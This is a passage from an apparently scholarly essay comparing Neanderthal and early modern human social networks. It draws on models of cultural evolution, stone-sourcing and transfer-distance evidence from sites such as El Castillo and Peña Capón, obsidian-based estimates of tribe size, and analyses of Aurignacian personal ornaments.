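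The samples may disagree partly because Henrich and colleagues' objection to census figures applies to some societies more than others. The sea limits how many people an islander can learn from, although Kline and Boyd still had to account for contact between islands. A forager group of 500 may share information with thousands of people in neighboring groups. Forager societies also probably vary less in size than farming societies. If the benefit of population grows with its logarithm, the expected differences would be small and hard to detect in 34 cases.

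Population history also complicates the comparison. Derex and Mesoudi cite models in which a growing population can have fewer tools than a smaller, shrinking one, because inventions take time to build up and to disappear. Two societies of equal size can therefore have different toolkits.

Derex and Mesoudi argue that risk determines how much people need elaborate tools, while population limits how elaborate those tools can become. If so, large populations could have either simple or complex toolkits, but small, isolated populations should have only simple ones. An ordinary correlation could easily miss this pattern. Arctic foragers are hard to reconcile with the argument because they lived at very low densities but made some of the most elaborate hunting gear known. Their toolkits fit only if they learned from people over a very wide area, which researchers would have to show separately.

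The relationship between population size and the speed of cultural evolution is weaker still outside technology. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* cites studies in which music and language do not clearly evolve faster in larger populations. These findings are less of a problem for the theory than the evidence from forager toolkits, because a longer song or a more complicated grammar is not necessarily more useful.

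### Why more links can mean less variety

In another model, Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018, *Divide and conquer*) also found that culture accumulates fastest at intermediate levels of fragmentation. Derex and Mesoudi add that if inventions are rare, even strongly separated groups will not become different enough for separation to help, and that if progress comes from refining one technique, restricting contact only slows it down. The best network structure therefore depends on the problem. People trying to make straighter arrow shafts should benefit from seeing as many arrow makers as possible. Inventing something like the bow, which joins a springy piece of wood to a cord, may be easier if different groups have been working on different things.

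The answer also depends on how success is measured. In a recent model from *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture*, adding links always raised the highest level of development a population reached. However, the average payoff was greatest at a moderate number of links, and the number of different traits fell steadily as links were added. Smolla and Akçay (2019), in *Cultural selection shapes network structure*, also found that better-connected groups became more proficient at fewer things. In their simulations, proficiency rose suddenly at about five links per person.

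These results pose a problem for archaeologists, who often measure technological complexity by counting types of tools. A population whose contacts widened might have made fewer types of tools but better ones, which would look like a decline in a simple count.

Experiments suggest that the effect of a network's shape depends on how people use their contacts. In *Characterizing the Interaction of Cultural Evolution Mechanisms in Experimental Social Networks* (2025), a network divided into clusters produced distinct musical cliques. This effect was much weaker when participants either could not choose what to copy or did not reproduce it themselves.

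Innovation also depends on what people already know. *Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution* (2025) combined simulations with an experiment in which 1,243 people tried to make discoveries by combining items. Knowing which things plausibly go together narrowed the search, and in the simulations this knowledge was especially helpful when combined with social learning. A visitor's idea is more useful to hosts who can guess what to do with it. Two equally connected populations could therefore gain different amounts from the same contacts, which makes it harder to separate the effects of networks from those of ability.

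People do not always take opportunities to learn from others. *It's not who you know*, a recent study of schoolchildren, found no association between a child's position in the classroom network and how much the child copied or innovated. A classroom is a poor stand-in for a forager society, because every child in it can see most of the others. But the result is a reason not to assume that a network of contacts shows who learns from whom.

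Innovation can also increase contact between groups. *Cultural evolution, social ratcheting and the evolution of human division of labour* describes a simulation of 15 groups that began with no links between them. Agents were more likely to seek partners in groups with more varied tools. When each agent could remember only a limited amount and tools passed between agents, the groups formed at least five times as many links as in the other scenarios. If real people behaved like this, richer technology could have helped create the wide networks of the Upper Paleolithic.

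The comparison with Neanderthals therefore depends on which groups were in contact as well as how often they met. Derex and Boyd suggest that wider Upper Paleolithic contacts may have produced new technology by bringing together groups with different skills. They predict that if two populations are the same size, the one with more markers of group identity should have the more complex culture, because those markers indicate separate traditions. If most Upper Paleolithic contacts were between groups that already did things the same way, these contacts would have helped people keep their skills but led to fewer new combinations.

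### What would settle the matter for foragers

The most useful missing evidence is a record of who taught what to whom. Derex and Mesoudi point out that researchers have mostly measured forager networks through interviews and physical proximity, and rarely measured how knowledge is passed on. A better study would follow several communities for decades, recording which techniques each person knows, where they learned them and which ones disappear when someone dies. It would also record how often a new technique combines ideas from different families or groups. Researchers could then use the measured rates of forgetting and invention in simulations like the one on the Agta network, to test whether sparse contact still leads to faster innovation than dense contact.

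The best network structure under one copying rule may not be best under another, so models also need to vary both the network and the copying rule. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution in Structured Populations*, a 2026 preprint by Leite, Reia and colleagues, compares several kinds of network under three rules: copying people at random, copying successful people and copying successful traits.

Even decades of fieldwork would cover only one or two generations. Fernández-López de Pablo, Romano and colleagues, in *Understanding hunter–gatherer cultural evolution needs network thinking*, argue that archaeology has to provide evidence over longer periods. They expect this evidence to show new techniques spreading among groups while the groups are well connected. As the links between areas in a region weaken, each area should develop its own style, and if the groups become small and isolated, some techniques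 should vanish.

The most informative cases would be regions where contact changed while population stayed roughly the same, with separate evidence for contact and population. If tools improved only after contact increased, that would support the view that contact drives technology. If tools improved first, that would suggest that better tools made wider contact possible. Fernández-López de Pablo and colleagues think the archaeological record is often good enough to reconstruct regional networks from the Upper Paleolithic onward, but that period excludes most of the Neanderthals' history.

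## How far stone travelled before and after modern humans reached Europe

Stone is the only evidence of contact that Neanderthals and early modern humans both left in large amounts. Broadly, Neanderthals used stone from close to home, while *Homo sapiens* also brought it from far away. Creanza and colleagues start from the observation that people moved materials more than 100 kilometres only sporadically in the Middle Palaeolithic, but regularly in the Upper Palaeolithic. However, some Neanderthal stone travelled several hundred kilometres, and it is often unclear whether a long transfer involved more than one group.

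### Matching a tool to an outcrop

The oldest way to trace flint and similar rocks is by eye, using color, texture and visible inclusions. This is practical for thousands of pieces, but rock from a single outcrop can vary in appearance, and burning or weathering can hide the original surface.

Herrero-Alonso, Maíllo-Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Neanderthal mobility over very long distances*, used a microscope to examine the fossils and minerals in 262 pieces of flint and a related rock, radiolarite, from Neanderthal layers at El Castillo cave in northern Spain. Seven pieces contained globigerinids, round plankton fossils that occur in flint from Tercis in southwestern France but in no known marine flint from the Cantabrian region around the cave. They could not identify 72 pieces, or 27% of the sample, because these were burned, had a white crust or lacked distinctive features.

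The third method is chemical. A laser vaporizes a line about a tenth of a millimeter wide on the tool, and a mass spectrometer measures the elements in the vapor. *Far-reaching hunter-gatherer networks during the Last Glacial Maximum in Western Europe* (Sánchez de la Torre, Mangado and colleagues, 2026) compared 103 artifacts from Peña Capón, a rock-shelter in central Spain, with 606 rock samples from 42 outcrops in Spain and France. Aluminum, boron and rubidium were among the elements that best separated French jasper-like chert from similar Spanish stone.

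Their results show that identifying stone by eye can be misleading. One unfinished spear point looked so unlike any known Iberian stone that the team collected samples in France. Chemical analysis then linked other pieces to the same French formation, including some that looked different from both the point and the French samples. By eye, the researchers would have assigned these pieces to a Spanish source or left them unidentified. They had French samples for comparison only because one piece looked French. The reliability of a chemical match depends on which outcrops have been sampled, since an unsampled outcrop might match equally well.

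Obsidian, or volcanic glass, should be the easiest stone to trace because its sources are few and chemically distinct (Moutsiou, 2014, *The Obsidian Evidence for the Scale of Social Life during the Palaeolithic*). However, the obsidian distances that researchers have used to compare Neanderthals with modern humans are measured from each site to the nearest known deposit, not to a source identified by chemistry, so some of the stone may have travelled farther (Pearce, 2013, *The Effects of Latitude on Hominin Social Network Maintenance*).

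Researchers also measure distance in different ways. Herrero-Alonso's team puts Tercis 427 kilometers from El Castillo along a modeled least-effort route, but the straight line on a modern map is only about 235 kilometers. The method matters much less at Peña Capón, where the modeled routes to France are 620 and 672 kilometers and the straight lines are about 5% shorter. Modeled routes therefore make the El Castillo distance look closer to the Upper Paleolithic record than straight lines would.

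### Typical distances and record distances

The archaeologist Jehanne Féblot-Augustins, whose work Pearce summarizes, sorted Middle Paleolithic stone into three zones by its distance from the site. Between 60 and 98% of the stone at a site came from within 5 kilometers, and people worked it at the site from raw block to finished tool. Another 5 to 20% came from 5 to 20 kilometers away, mostly as prepared cores and finished tools. Less than 5%, and usually 1 or 2%, came from farther away, and most of it was in the last stages of use.

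The first two zones fit within the 15 to 25 kilometers that recent foragers travel from a base camp to find food. A band could have collected most Neanderthal stone during an ordinary week, so this stone is not evidence of contact between groups.

A small share of the stone came from distant sources, and some of it travelled very far. Herrero-Alonso and colleagues list transfers of 200 kilometers at ExCasino in Italy, 254 at Champ Grand in France, and 300 at Mezmaiskaya and Matuzka in the Caucasus. The table below compares the longest distances in Pearce's compilation with those from the two Spanish sites.

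| Material and region | Longest Middle Paleolithic distance | Longest Upper Paleolithic distance |
|---|---|---|
| Stone other than obsidian, western Europe | Over 100 km; 427 km at El Castillo (modeled route) | Rarely over 300 km; 620–672 km at Peña Capón (modeled route) |
| Stone other than obsidian, central Europe | 300 km | 450 km, and occasionally over 800 km late in the period |
| Obsidian, central and southeastern Europe | 250–300 km | Over 400 km |
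| Obsidian, Near East | 200–250 km | 200–250 km |
| Obsidian, East Africa | 150–200 km | 150–200 km |

The African row covers the Middle and Later Stone Age, the nearest equivalents to the European periods.

In Europe, the longest distances grew by roughly half or more. Except at the two Spanish sites, they were also longer in central Europe than in the west in both periods, so location may explain part of the pattern. Sánchez de la Torre and colleagues note that most known transfers of more than 200 to 300 kilometers come from eastern Europe, East Asia and North America. Foragers in colder, less productive country live farther apart and cover more ground. Southwestern France has plenty of good flint, so people there had less reason to carry stone a long way. Comparing French Neanderthals with *Homo sapiens* on the plains of central Europe would therefore exaggerate the difference between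 the two populations.

Neanderthals and early modern humans both used Mezmaiskaya Cave in the Caucasus. NovoScriptorium's *Neanderthal populations from different Caucasus regions evidently had strong social connections* (2019) reproduces part of a study that found the two populations differed significantly in how they used distant rocks. The modern humans relied heavily on good stone from 20 to 100 kilometers away, but their range usually did not exceed about 100 kilometers, well short of the longest Neanderthal transfer from the cave. So modern humans there made more use of stone from middling distances, but did not necessarily bring it from farther away than Neanderthals had.

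### A few long transfers or a steady flow

A record distance shows that at least one piece of stone was carried that far. To show that people were in regular contact, archaeologists need to find stone from distant sources in layer after layer and in reasonable quantities. The two Spanish sites illustrate the difference.

The El Castillo layers date from between about 70,000 and 45,000 years ago and contain some 6,000 stone pieces, not counting small chips. Only seven of these, about one in 860, came from Tercis, and they were found in three of the five layers. Another 30 or so came from flint sources at least 161 kilometers away and were found in four of the layers. Bringing stone from these sources looks more like a recurring habit, though the pieces make up only about half a percent of the total.

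At Peña Capón, the stone from France is almost as rare. Three layers contained one piece each, and two more pieces lay on the surface. Chert from the Duero and Ebro basins was more common. It made up 2.6 to 18.5% of the pieces studied in each layer from the Solutrean (the culture that followed the Gravettian in southwestern Europe) and the phase just before it. The researchers estimate that these sources were 8.7 and 10.5 days away. This chert kept arriving for at least 3,200 years, which is probably better evidence of regular contact than the record-breaking French pieces.

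The percentages from the two sites are hard to compare. Most tools at El Castillo are quartzite, whose sources the team did not trace, whereas the Peña Capón figures cover only chert. The Peña Capón sample also includes most of the retouched tools but only a selection of the other pieces. If people carried finished tools farther than waste, this sample will overstate the share of distant stone.

### Obsidian and the size of communities

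The distance a stone travelled doesn't by itself show what kind of community it passed through. In *Using obsidian transfer distances to explore social network maintenance in late Pleistocene hunter-gatherers*, Pearce and Moutsiou (2014) tried to infer this by comparing the longest obsidian transfers with the territories of recent foragers. They took the kind of community whose territory matched best to be the largest in which people could have stayed in contact.

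Pearce's thesis sets out the calculation. She used records of 178 forager societies and divided each society's total territory by its population to get the area per person. Multiplying that area by the number of people in a band or gathering gave the area each layer of society would occupy. She then treated the area as a circle and calculated its radius:

radius = √(number of people ÷ (density × π))

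The best match for Ice Age Europe was a set of 40 societies from subarctic and mid-latitude forests.

| Layer of society | Median radius | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| Band when most dispersed | 24 km | 42 km |
| Band when most gathered | 40 km | 86 km |
| Periodic gathering of several bands | 74 km | 143 km |
| Whole tribe, usually sharing a language | 146 km | 458 km |

The longest obsidian transfers by modern humans were about 400 kilometers at high latitudes and 200 kilometers in tropical and subtropical Africa. In both cases, only the tribe's territory is large enough to span the distance. At the lowest density recorded in the northern forests, 0.003 people per square kilometer, an idealized tribe of 1,500 people would occupy 500,000 square kilometers, a circle with a radius of 399 kilometers. At the lowest African density, 0.01, the radius would be 219 kilometers.

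The Neanderthal maximum of 300 kilometers is also too long for any group smaller than a tribe. Pearce and Moutsiou therefore conclude that Neanderthals could have kept a tribe together, but that their tribes were substantially smaller than those of modern humans in similar environments. At the same density, a circle of 300 kilometers holds 848 people and one of 400 kilometers holds 1,508. Pearce and Moutsiou suggest that modern humans met less often because they had more ground to cover, and so needed ornaments and figurines to maintain their ties, while Neanderthals could have managed without them.

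The evidence that Neanderthal transfers reached beyond the band is stronger than the evidence that Neanderthals had smaller tribes than modern humans. Transfer distances alone cannot establish the size of a tribe, which also depends on the assumed population density. At the median density for the northern forests, 0.011 people per square kilometer, the Neanderthal circle would hold about 3,100 people, more than twice the idealized tribe. If Neanderthals lived nearly twice as densely as modern humans, a radius of 300 kilometers would imply tribes of equal size. Pearce thinks Neanderthals more likely lived less densely, because their heavier bodies needed more food, in which case their tribes would have been even smaller.

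Pearce also warns that the modern human distances may be longer because the climate was getting worse. Moutsiou (2011), whose thesis supplied the distances, found that obsidian traveled farther when the climate deteriorated, and the Upper Paleolithic includes the coldest part of the last ice age. This fits the insurance view, in which people needed distant partners more in hard times. But some of the 100-kilometer gap between the populations could then be due to climate.

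Obsidian transfers in East Africa also make it difficult to infer tribes from distance. From the Early Stone Age, which began long before *Homo sapiens* existed, to the Later Stone Age, the longest transfers there stayed between 150 and 200 kilometers. Either much earlier humans also had tribes, or a simpler way of life can produce transfers of the same length and the match with tribal territories may be a coincidence.

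### French stone at Peña Capón

The strongest chemical evidence of long-distance transport in the European Paleolithic comes from Peña Capón. At least four artifacts from the site match a rock formation on the western edge of France's Massif Central. Three match outcrops near Saint-Sulpice-d'Excideuil in the Dordogne, 620 kilometers away by the modeled route. The fourth may come from there or from Mauprévoir, 672 kilometers away. A fifth piece resembled French stone in some analyses but was an outlier in others.

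Sánchez de la Torre and colleagues call this the longest confirmed distance for a worked stone in Paleolithic Europe. Pearce's compilation includes central European transfers of more than 800 kilometers, so the claim holds only if those transfers are not counted as confirmed.

The French pieces from the excavated layers are between about 25,300 and 23,900 years old, some 15,000 years younger than the last Neanderthals. They show what *Homo sapiens* could do in a very cold period, after many generations in Europe, but they are poor evidence for how far the first arrivals' contacts reached.

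The researchers give several reasons to think that the stone arrived by exchange:

- A return trip to the farther outcrop would take about 284 hours of walking, or almost 36 days at eight hours a day.
- The sources of the stone in one layer enclose nearly 89,000 square kilometers. Even the Baffinland Inuit, who were among the most mobile foragers on record, used only about 25,000 in a year.
- The French stone was not the best available for making tools, so people had little practical reason to fetch it.
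- The unfinished spear point had never served as a weapon or a knife, but its surfaces had wear from being carried. Marta Sánchez de la Torre told Ara's *Humanity was already weaving social networks spanning thousands of square kilometers* (2026) that it had traveled in a leather bag and probably had symbolic value.

They propose that the stone passed through at least six neighboring maximal bands (communities of bands), and that the ties between them helped groups survive the cold. Cave art 9 kilometers from the site also resembles art in the Dordogne and Charente, which makes some connection with France more likely.

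The case against an ordinary foraging trip is convincing, but the case for a chain of gifts is less so. Someone who left France to marry into a Spanish group could have carried the stone, and would have had to walk only one way. The area of 89,000 square kilometers is based on stone that people left over many years, so a single group need not have covered all of it in one year. The argument from symbolism fits the spear point better than the other pieces, which are flakes and fragments. Some of these could be mistaken for Spanish stone, so their owners may not have valued them for looking exotic.

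Sánchez de la Torre and colleagues also say the network lasted about 1,400 years. But three layers each held one French piece, which fits three separate episodes centuries apart equally well.

### Why carried and exchanged stone look alike

A flint blade found 300 kilometers from its outcrop looks the same whether one person carried it there on a single journey, a band moved it in stages as it followed the herds, or half a dozen people each gave it to a neighbor. Herrero-Alonso and colleagues point out that a later visitor could also have picked up an old tool at an abandoned camp and taken it farther.

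Archaeologists most often use distance to decide between these histories, reasoning that stone from beyond a band's territory must have come from other people. But they use different thresholds. Pearce reports that Clive Gamble puts the limit of everyday life at about 100 kilometers, while Ben Marwick infers an exchange network only when stone travelled more than 300. Several Neanderthal sites had wider social contacts by Gamble's standard, but the Neanderthal record barely meets Marwick's, under which people in Africa had exchange networks about 130,000 years ago.

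Evidence from recent foragers does not give a clear distance cutoff between exchange and travel either. Some hxaro partners among the Ju/'hoansi lived 200 kilometers apart and visited each other in person. A tool found that far from its source could have been a gift, or a visitor could have dropped it.

Dispatches from Turtle Island's *Neanderthal social structure summarized* (2012) quotes an archaeological analysis in which Neanderthal bands probably used territories of about 1,250 to 2,800 square kilometers, equivalent to circles with a radius of 20 to 30 kilometers. The few stone pieces from more than 50 kilometers away, and sometimes more than 300, are finished tools rather than raw blocks. The quoted interpretation is that people carried them as personal equipment to occasional meetings between bands. This is plausible, but people on any long trip would also take finished tools and leave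 heavy blocks behind, even if they weren't going to meet anyone.

Another clue is how quickly a type of stone becomes scarcer with distance. In down-the-line exchange, each group keeps some of the stone it receives and passes on the rest, so the stone should become steadily rarer. If five groups, one every 120 kilometers, each passed on a fifth of the French stone they received, one piece in 3,125 would travel the full 600 kilometers. A single band that walked the same route and discarded four-fifths of its remaining French stone in each 120-kilometer stretch would also arrive with one piece in 3,125, and would leave the same amounts along the way. A smooth decline is therefore consistent with exchange but doesn't rule out travel by a single band.

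The amount of stone does not always decline smoothly with distance from its source. *Obsidian in the Upper Palaeolithic of Iberia* describes obsidian at La Boja in southeastern Spain, 125 kilometers from its source at Carboneras. No Upper Paleolithic site closer to the source has produced any, although some would be expected there. Someone may have carried the obsidian straight to La Boja, or archaeologists may not yet have found the camps where it changed hands.

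The evidence from Peña Capón has a similar gap. The exchange model requires many groups between central Spain and France, but archaeologists know of too few sites there to support such a network. The researchers attribute this to a lack of fieldwork and predict that new sites will contain French stone, with more of it closer to France. If well-excavated sites along the route still lack French stone, that would be evidence for a few direct journeys instead.

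Much later cases can be just as hard to interpret. *Central Oregon obsidian from a submerged early Holocene archaeological site* reports Oregon obsidian found beneath Lake Huron, on the other side of the Rocky Mountains and the Great Plains. The paper suggests that the stone passed through several hands, but calls the different means of transport "notoriously difficult" to separate. Maori sites in New Zealand from 1500 to 1769 offer far more context. McCoy and Carpenter (2014), in *Strategies for Obtaining Obsidian in Pre-European Contact Era New Zealand*, concluded that people probably collected most of the obsidian themselves, especially from islands within 60 to 70 kilometers, rather than relying mainly on exchange, even though warfare was constant.

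Pop, Wilson and Browne simulated how groups would use and move stone without exchange across an area of about 100 by 100 kilometers around Bau de l'Aubesier, a Neanderthal site in southeastern France. The tools left at the site date from roughly 200,000 to 100,000 years ago. They concluded that Neanderthals chose their stone selectively and knew where to find it over a large area. Neanderthals could have gained this knowledge from their own travels, from talking to other people or from both. Similar models over longer distances could provide a baseline for how much distant stone would turn up without any exchange.

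Herrero-Alonso and colleagues think exchange is the most plausible explanation for the stone at El Castillo that came from more than 100 kilometers away, possibly with intermediaries for the Tercis flint. They rightly caution that so few pieces allow little more than conjecture. If they are right about exchange, some Neanderthals had contacts well beyond their own territory. If a Neanderthal instead carried the flint in person, that person crossed land that other groups probably used, which would have been difficult if those groups were always hostile.

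### Sampling and a fairer comparison

Small samples can easily miss the rare pieces of stone that travelled very far. If one piece in 200 came from very far away, an archaeologist who traced 100 pieces would have a 61% chance of finding no such piece. With 1,000 pieces, the chance would be less than 1%. A longer maximum distance in the Upper Paleolithic could therefore arise partly because archaeologists have traced more stone from that period.

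Excavation methods also greatly affect how much of a collection is flint. When Hugo Obermaier's team dug at El Castillo between 1910 and 1914, they did not keep the smaller pieces. Flint makes up 60% of their collection, but only about 3 to 10% of what modern excavators found in the corresponding layers. The modern sample, however, comes from just 3 square meters of the site. Because of these limitations, Herrero-Alonso and colleagues cannot tell whether changes between layers reflect changes in how Neanderthals lived.

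Sánchez de la Torre and colleagues point out that archaeologists usually compare tools with outcrops in the surrounding region and seldom work with specialists from farther away. Archaeologists have long expected Neanderthals to stay close to home, so they may have had even less reason to check distant outcrops as sources of Neanderthal stone. The 72 unidentified pieces at El Castillo could be local, or some could come from farther away than Tercis.

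A fair test would compare late Neanderthal and early *Homo sapiens* layers in the same region, ideally in the same cave, from the few thousand years on either side of the change from one to the other. El Castillo has Gravettian layers above the Neanderthal ones, but they are too late for this test. Researchers would have to take a random sample of all the stone in each layer, compare it with the same outcrops using the same chemical methods, and report what share came from each distance. A sharp rise in stone from distant sources across several regions, with no matching change in climate or hunting, would be good evidence that *Homo sapiens* had wider contacts. If the shares were similar, stone would no longer support the network explanation, and it is the most plentiful evidence for it.

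Even a clear rise in distance would not show whether people carried the stone themselves or got it through exchange. Strontium in human teeth could help, because it reflects where a person grew up. If the people at a site grew up locally but used stone from hundreds of kilometers away, exchange would be more likely, though adults might still have made long trips. Evidence that stone moved in both directions would also help. Sánchez de la Torre and colleagues expect stone from central Spain to turn up elsewhere in their proposed network, and Spanish chert in French camps of the same age would be hard to explain by a single traveler from France.

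## What shells and beads say about Aurignacian contacts

Unlike stone, beads and pendants were not needed for hunting. Archaeologists hope that Aurignacian ornaments can show which groups of early *Homo sapiens* in Europe were in touch with each other. The finds suggest that people shared fashions across hundreds of kilometers, but also that regions differed. However, early excavators missed most of the small beads, and very few Neanderthal ornaments survive for comparison.

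### What an ornament can signal

A hunter's campmates already know his age, his family and whether he is married. People who meet him once a year may not, but they can learn some of this from what he wears. Ornaments are therefore most useful as signals between people who don't know each other well, and ties between such people matter most to the network explanation. According to a summary in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, the archaeologist Francesco d'Errico argues in a 2011 chapter that others can read a wearer's status only if they share the rules that link the ornament to its meaning.

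Function also limits the shape of a bead less than the shape of a tool, so two camps that made the same elaborate bead are less likely to have invented it independently.

Ornaments are hard to interpret because they have many uses. Vanhaeren and d'Errico (2011), in *L'émergence du corps paré*, found at least fourteen in accounts of recent societies. Turkana girls in Kenya wore beaded aprons that grew longer as they neared marriageable age, while Zulu girls gave boys necklaces whose colors and patterns expressed the girls' feelings. Some people wear amulets under their clothes, where they signal nothing to others. An archaeologist who finds one loose bead on a cave floor usually cannot tell which of these uses it had. Ornaments also travel farther than other goods in traditional societies, because they are light and sturdy, so a bead may have passed through many hands.

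### Fourteen sets of sites

In *Aurignacian ethno-linguistic geography of Europe revealed by personal ornaments*, Vanhaeren and d'Errico (2006) made the most ambitious attempt to map Aurignacian groups. They recorded which of 157 bead types occurred at each of 98 sites, then used three methods to look for patterns.

The first method, seriation, rearranges a table of sites and bead types until sites with similar beads are next to each other. Suppose one site has bead types 1 and 2, another has 2 and 3, and a third has 3 and 4. Seriation puts the second site in the middle because it shares a type with each of the others, which have none in common. The second method, correspondence analysis, plots sites as points that are closer together the more their bead types overlap. The researchers then used mapping software to see whether sites with similar beads were also geographically close.

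The Aurignacian sites fell into fourteen geographically compact sets along a gradient that runs counterclockwise from the northern plains, through western and southern Europe, to the eastern Alps. These sets formed three larger blocs.

| Bloc | Regions | Shares bead types with |
|---|---|---|
| Northern | Northern Europe | Western bloc only |
| Western | Western France, southern France, Spain | Both other blocs |
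| Southeastern | Rhône valley, Italy, Greece, Austria | Western bloc only |

Vanhaeren and d'Errico concluded that the pattern reflects ethnic and linguistic groups. They reasoned that recent peoples mark their identity both with beads that only they use and with particular combinations of beads they share with their neighbors. The Aurignacian sites show both kinds of difference, and they argued that neither the age of the sites nor the supply of raw materials could explain them.

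The inference from beads to languages is the weakest part of this argument. Speakers of the same language may wear different beads, even if peoples with different languages usually do too. Beads would also change gradually from region to region if people simply copied their neighbors, without any ethnic boundaries.

The northern and southeastern blocs had no bead types in common, although each shared some with the west. This matters more to the network explanation than the claim about language, which the explanation does not depend on. If the sample is reliable, Aurignacian fashions spread between neighboring regions but seldom crossed the continent. *Population dynamics and socio-spatial organization of the Aurignacian* accepts the three blocs as evidence of social interaction and maps them alongside the areas where it locates the Aurignacian population.

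### Whether distance explains the pattern

People generally meet their neighbors more often than distant strangers, so beads should become less alike with distance even if everybody belongs to one people. Geneticists call the equivalent pattern in DNA "isolation by distance". In 2015, Kovacevic and colleagues simulated groups that either did or did not prefer to interact with culturally similar groups, and compared the results with the Aurignacian data. They concluded that the ornaments could not be used to identify ethnic groups. Vanhaeren and d'Errico co-wrote the study, which undermined their own earlier conclusion.

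A direct test of distance came from d’Errico, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Multivariate analyses of Aurignacian and Gravettian personal ornaments support cultural continuity*. They updated the Aurignacian data and measured the similarity of each pair of sites with the Jaccard index:

similarity = number of bead types found at both sites ÷ number found at either site

The average Aurignacian site has seven bead types. Two such sites that share three types have 11 different types between them, so their similarity is 3/11, or 0.27. The correlation between dissimilarity in beads and straight-line distance between sites was only 0.04, which could be due to chance (p = 0.106).

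Distance did matter at short range. Sites within about 300 kilometers of each other had more similar beads than average, and sites more than about 800 kilometers apart had less similar ones. This pattern may not show up in the overall correlation because once two sites have no beads in common, greater distance cannot make them any less alike. In the Aurignacian data, only about one in 18 pairs of sites had a similarity above 0.2.

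Straight-line distance is also a poor measure for a gradient that curves around the Alps. The northern plains and the eastern Alps are at opposite ends of the gradient but fairly close on a map. If people and fashions moved mainly around the mountains, distance along their routes might explain much more than the test suggests. The test is worth repeating with walking routes, which archaeologists already use for stone.

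Other methods find fewer groups. d'Errico and colleagues sorted Aurignacian and Gravettian sites together by their beads, without using their locations, and got two clusters instead of fourteen. One contained 15 sites, mostly in France and Italy, with more than ten bead types each, largely seashells. The other contained the remaining sites, from every part of Europe. A network linking similar Aurignacian sites had three clusters, and sites in the Dordogne region of southwestern France appeared in two of them. Fully carved ornaments, unlike pierced teeth and shells, divided more clearly into a Mediterranean group and a group from Atlantic Europe and north of the Alps.

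The broad contrast between the Mediterranean and the north therefore looks more secure than the fourteen sets. d'Errico's team is now more cautious about what the sets represent, and accepts that ornaments may have marked regional traditions, social roles or individual taste, which need not match ethnic groups. Aurignacian ornaments were similar only over short distances, whereas Gravettian beads resembled each other up to about 1,000 kilometers apart. The team takes this as a sign that Aurignacian networks were more regional. If so, *Homo sapiens* networks soon after the Neanderthals disappeared were narrower than Gravettian finds alone would suggest.

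### Seashells far from the sea

Three of the five most common Aurignacian ornaments are shells: tubular tusk shells, tower-shaped *Turritella* shells, and moon snails. The other two are the canine teeth of red deer and foxes. People could get those teeth in much of Europe, so finding deer teeth at two distant sites is weak evidence of contact. A shell from a particular coast is potentially better evidence.

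Fumane, a cave in the foothills of the Italian Alps, has one of the more varied shell collections. It includes *Homalopoma sanguineum*, a small red sea snail, and several species of *Nassarius* and *Glycymeris*. Today the cave is about 110 kilometers from the nearest coast, and the Dordogne sites are about 180 kilometers from the Atlantic and 260 from the Mediterranean. These distances were greater in the Ice Age, when the sea was lower and the coasts lay farther out.

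In the cluster of 15 sites with many shells, which includes sites in the Dordogne, most of the shells belong to species available either on both the Atlantic and Mediterranean coasts or only on the Mediterranean. A fresh Mediterranean shell in the Dordogne would have traveled farther than the greatest distance between hxaro partners. Isturitz, a cave in the western Pyrenees, is only about 30 kilometers from today's Atlantic coast, so a band could itself have collected the 15 pierced periwinkles found in the cave's oldest Aurignacian layers.

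Not every seashell comes from a beach, however. Ancient seas covered much of Europe, and their shells weather out of the ground far inland. A forager may have picked up a seashell beside a stream without going anywhere near the coast or meeting anyone who had. Researchers can tell fossil shells from fresh ones in several ways:

- **Species.** A shell from a species that died out long before people reached Europe must be a fossil. This does not help with species that are still alive.
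- **Shape and wear.** Researchers compare the size, shape and surface of the shells with collections from modern beaches and from fossil beds.
- **Strontium.** The ratio of strontium isotopes in seawater is nearly the same around the world at any one time but has changed over millions of years. A shell preserves the ratio of the sea in which it grew, so an ancient fossil usually differs from a recent shell.

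Vanhaeren, d'Errico and two colleagues measured strontium isotope ratios in tusk shells from a child's burial at La Madeleine in the Dordogne. The ratios indicated that the shells came from beaches on the Atlantic coast, which was then 40 kilometers farther away than it is now, even though fossil beds nearer the site had plenty of tusk shells. People evidently preferred fresh shells or got them from others who lived nearer the sea. The burial is about 30,000 years younger than the earliest Aurignacian sites, so it demonstrates the method but is not evidence about Aurignacian habits.

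Nobody has established whether most Aurignacian shells are fossils. d'Errico and colleagues did not examine all the ornaments themselves, and say many tusk shells and *Glycymeris* shells would need direct study. They think the ones found far from the coast are the most likely to be fossils. This weakens the argument for contact, because those shells would otherwise be the best evidence for it.

Amber can also seem to come from farther away than it did. Chemical tests on seven pieces from Isturitz were consistent with an outcrop at Saint-Lon-les-Mines, about 30 kilometers from the cave, and ruled out the Baltic source that early researchers had suspected.

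### The beads that early excavators missed

White and Normand (2015), in *Early and Archaic Aurignacian Personal Ornaments from Isturitz Cave*, argue that much of the data behind the map of fourteen sets is unreliable. Excavators at some sites in southwestern France still used sieves with holes of 5 mm or more in the 1980s, and many had no interest in beads. Modern teams wash all the sediment through a mesh of about 1.5 mm. White and Normand compared the results and estimate that early excavations missed more than 90% of small objects.

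Losses on this scale can make similar sites look different. Suppose people at two camps wore the same bead types, and an excavator has a probability p of finding each type at each camp. On average, about p ÷ (2 − p) of the recovered types will turn up at both camps. If p is one half, the camps appear to share only a third of their types, and if p is one tenth, about 5%. Careful excavation could also explain why some sites have more than ten types and most have far fewer, although d'Errico and colleagues suggest that several groups gathered at the richer sites.

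White and Normand's second objection is that many collections mix beads from several thousand years, because early excavators didn't separate the layers. At Isturitz, where modern excavation has produced more than 200 ornaments, fashions changed over time. The teeth used as ornaments are mainly from bovids (the cattle family) in the older Aurignacian layers, but mainly from foxes, deer and humans in the later ones. Bovid bones are equally common among the food remains of both periods, so a shortage of bovid teeth doesn't explain the change.

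Brassempouy, about 60 kilometers away, has no bovid teeth among its Aurignacian ornaments. White had considered chance, a border between two groups, or a difference in date as explanations, and thought chance unlikely because the samples were large. The change within Isturitz makes a difference in date more plausible. An archaeologist who pooled all its layers could easily mistake a change over time for a border.

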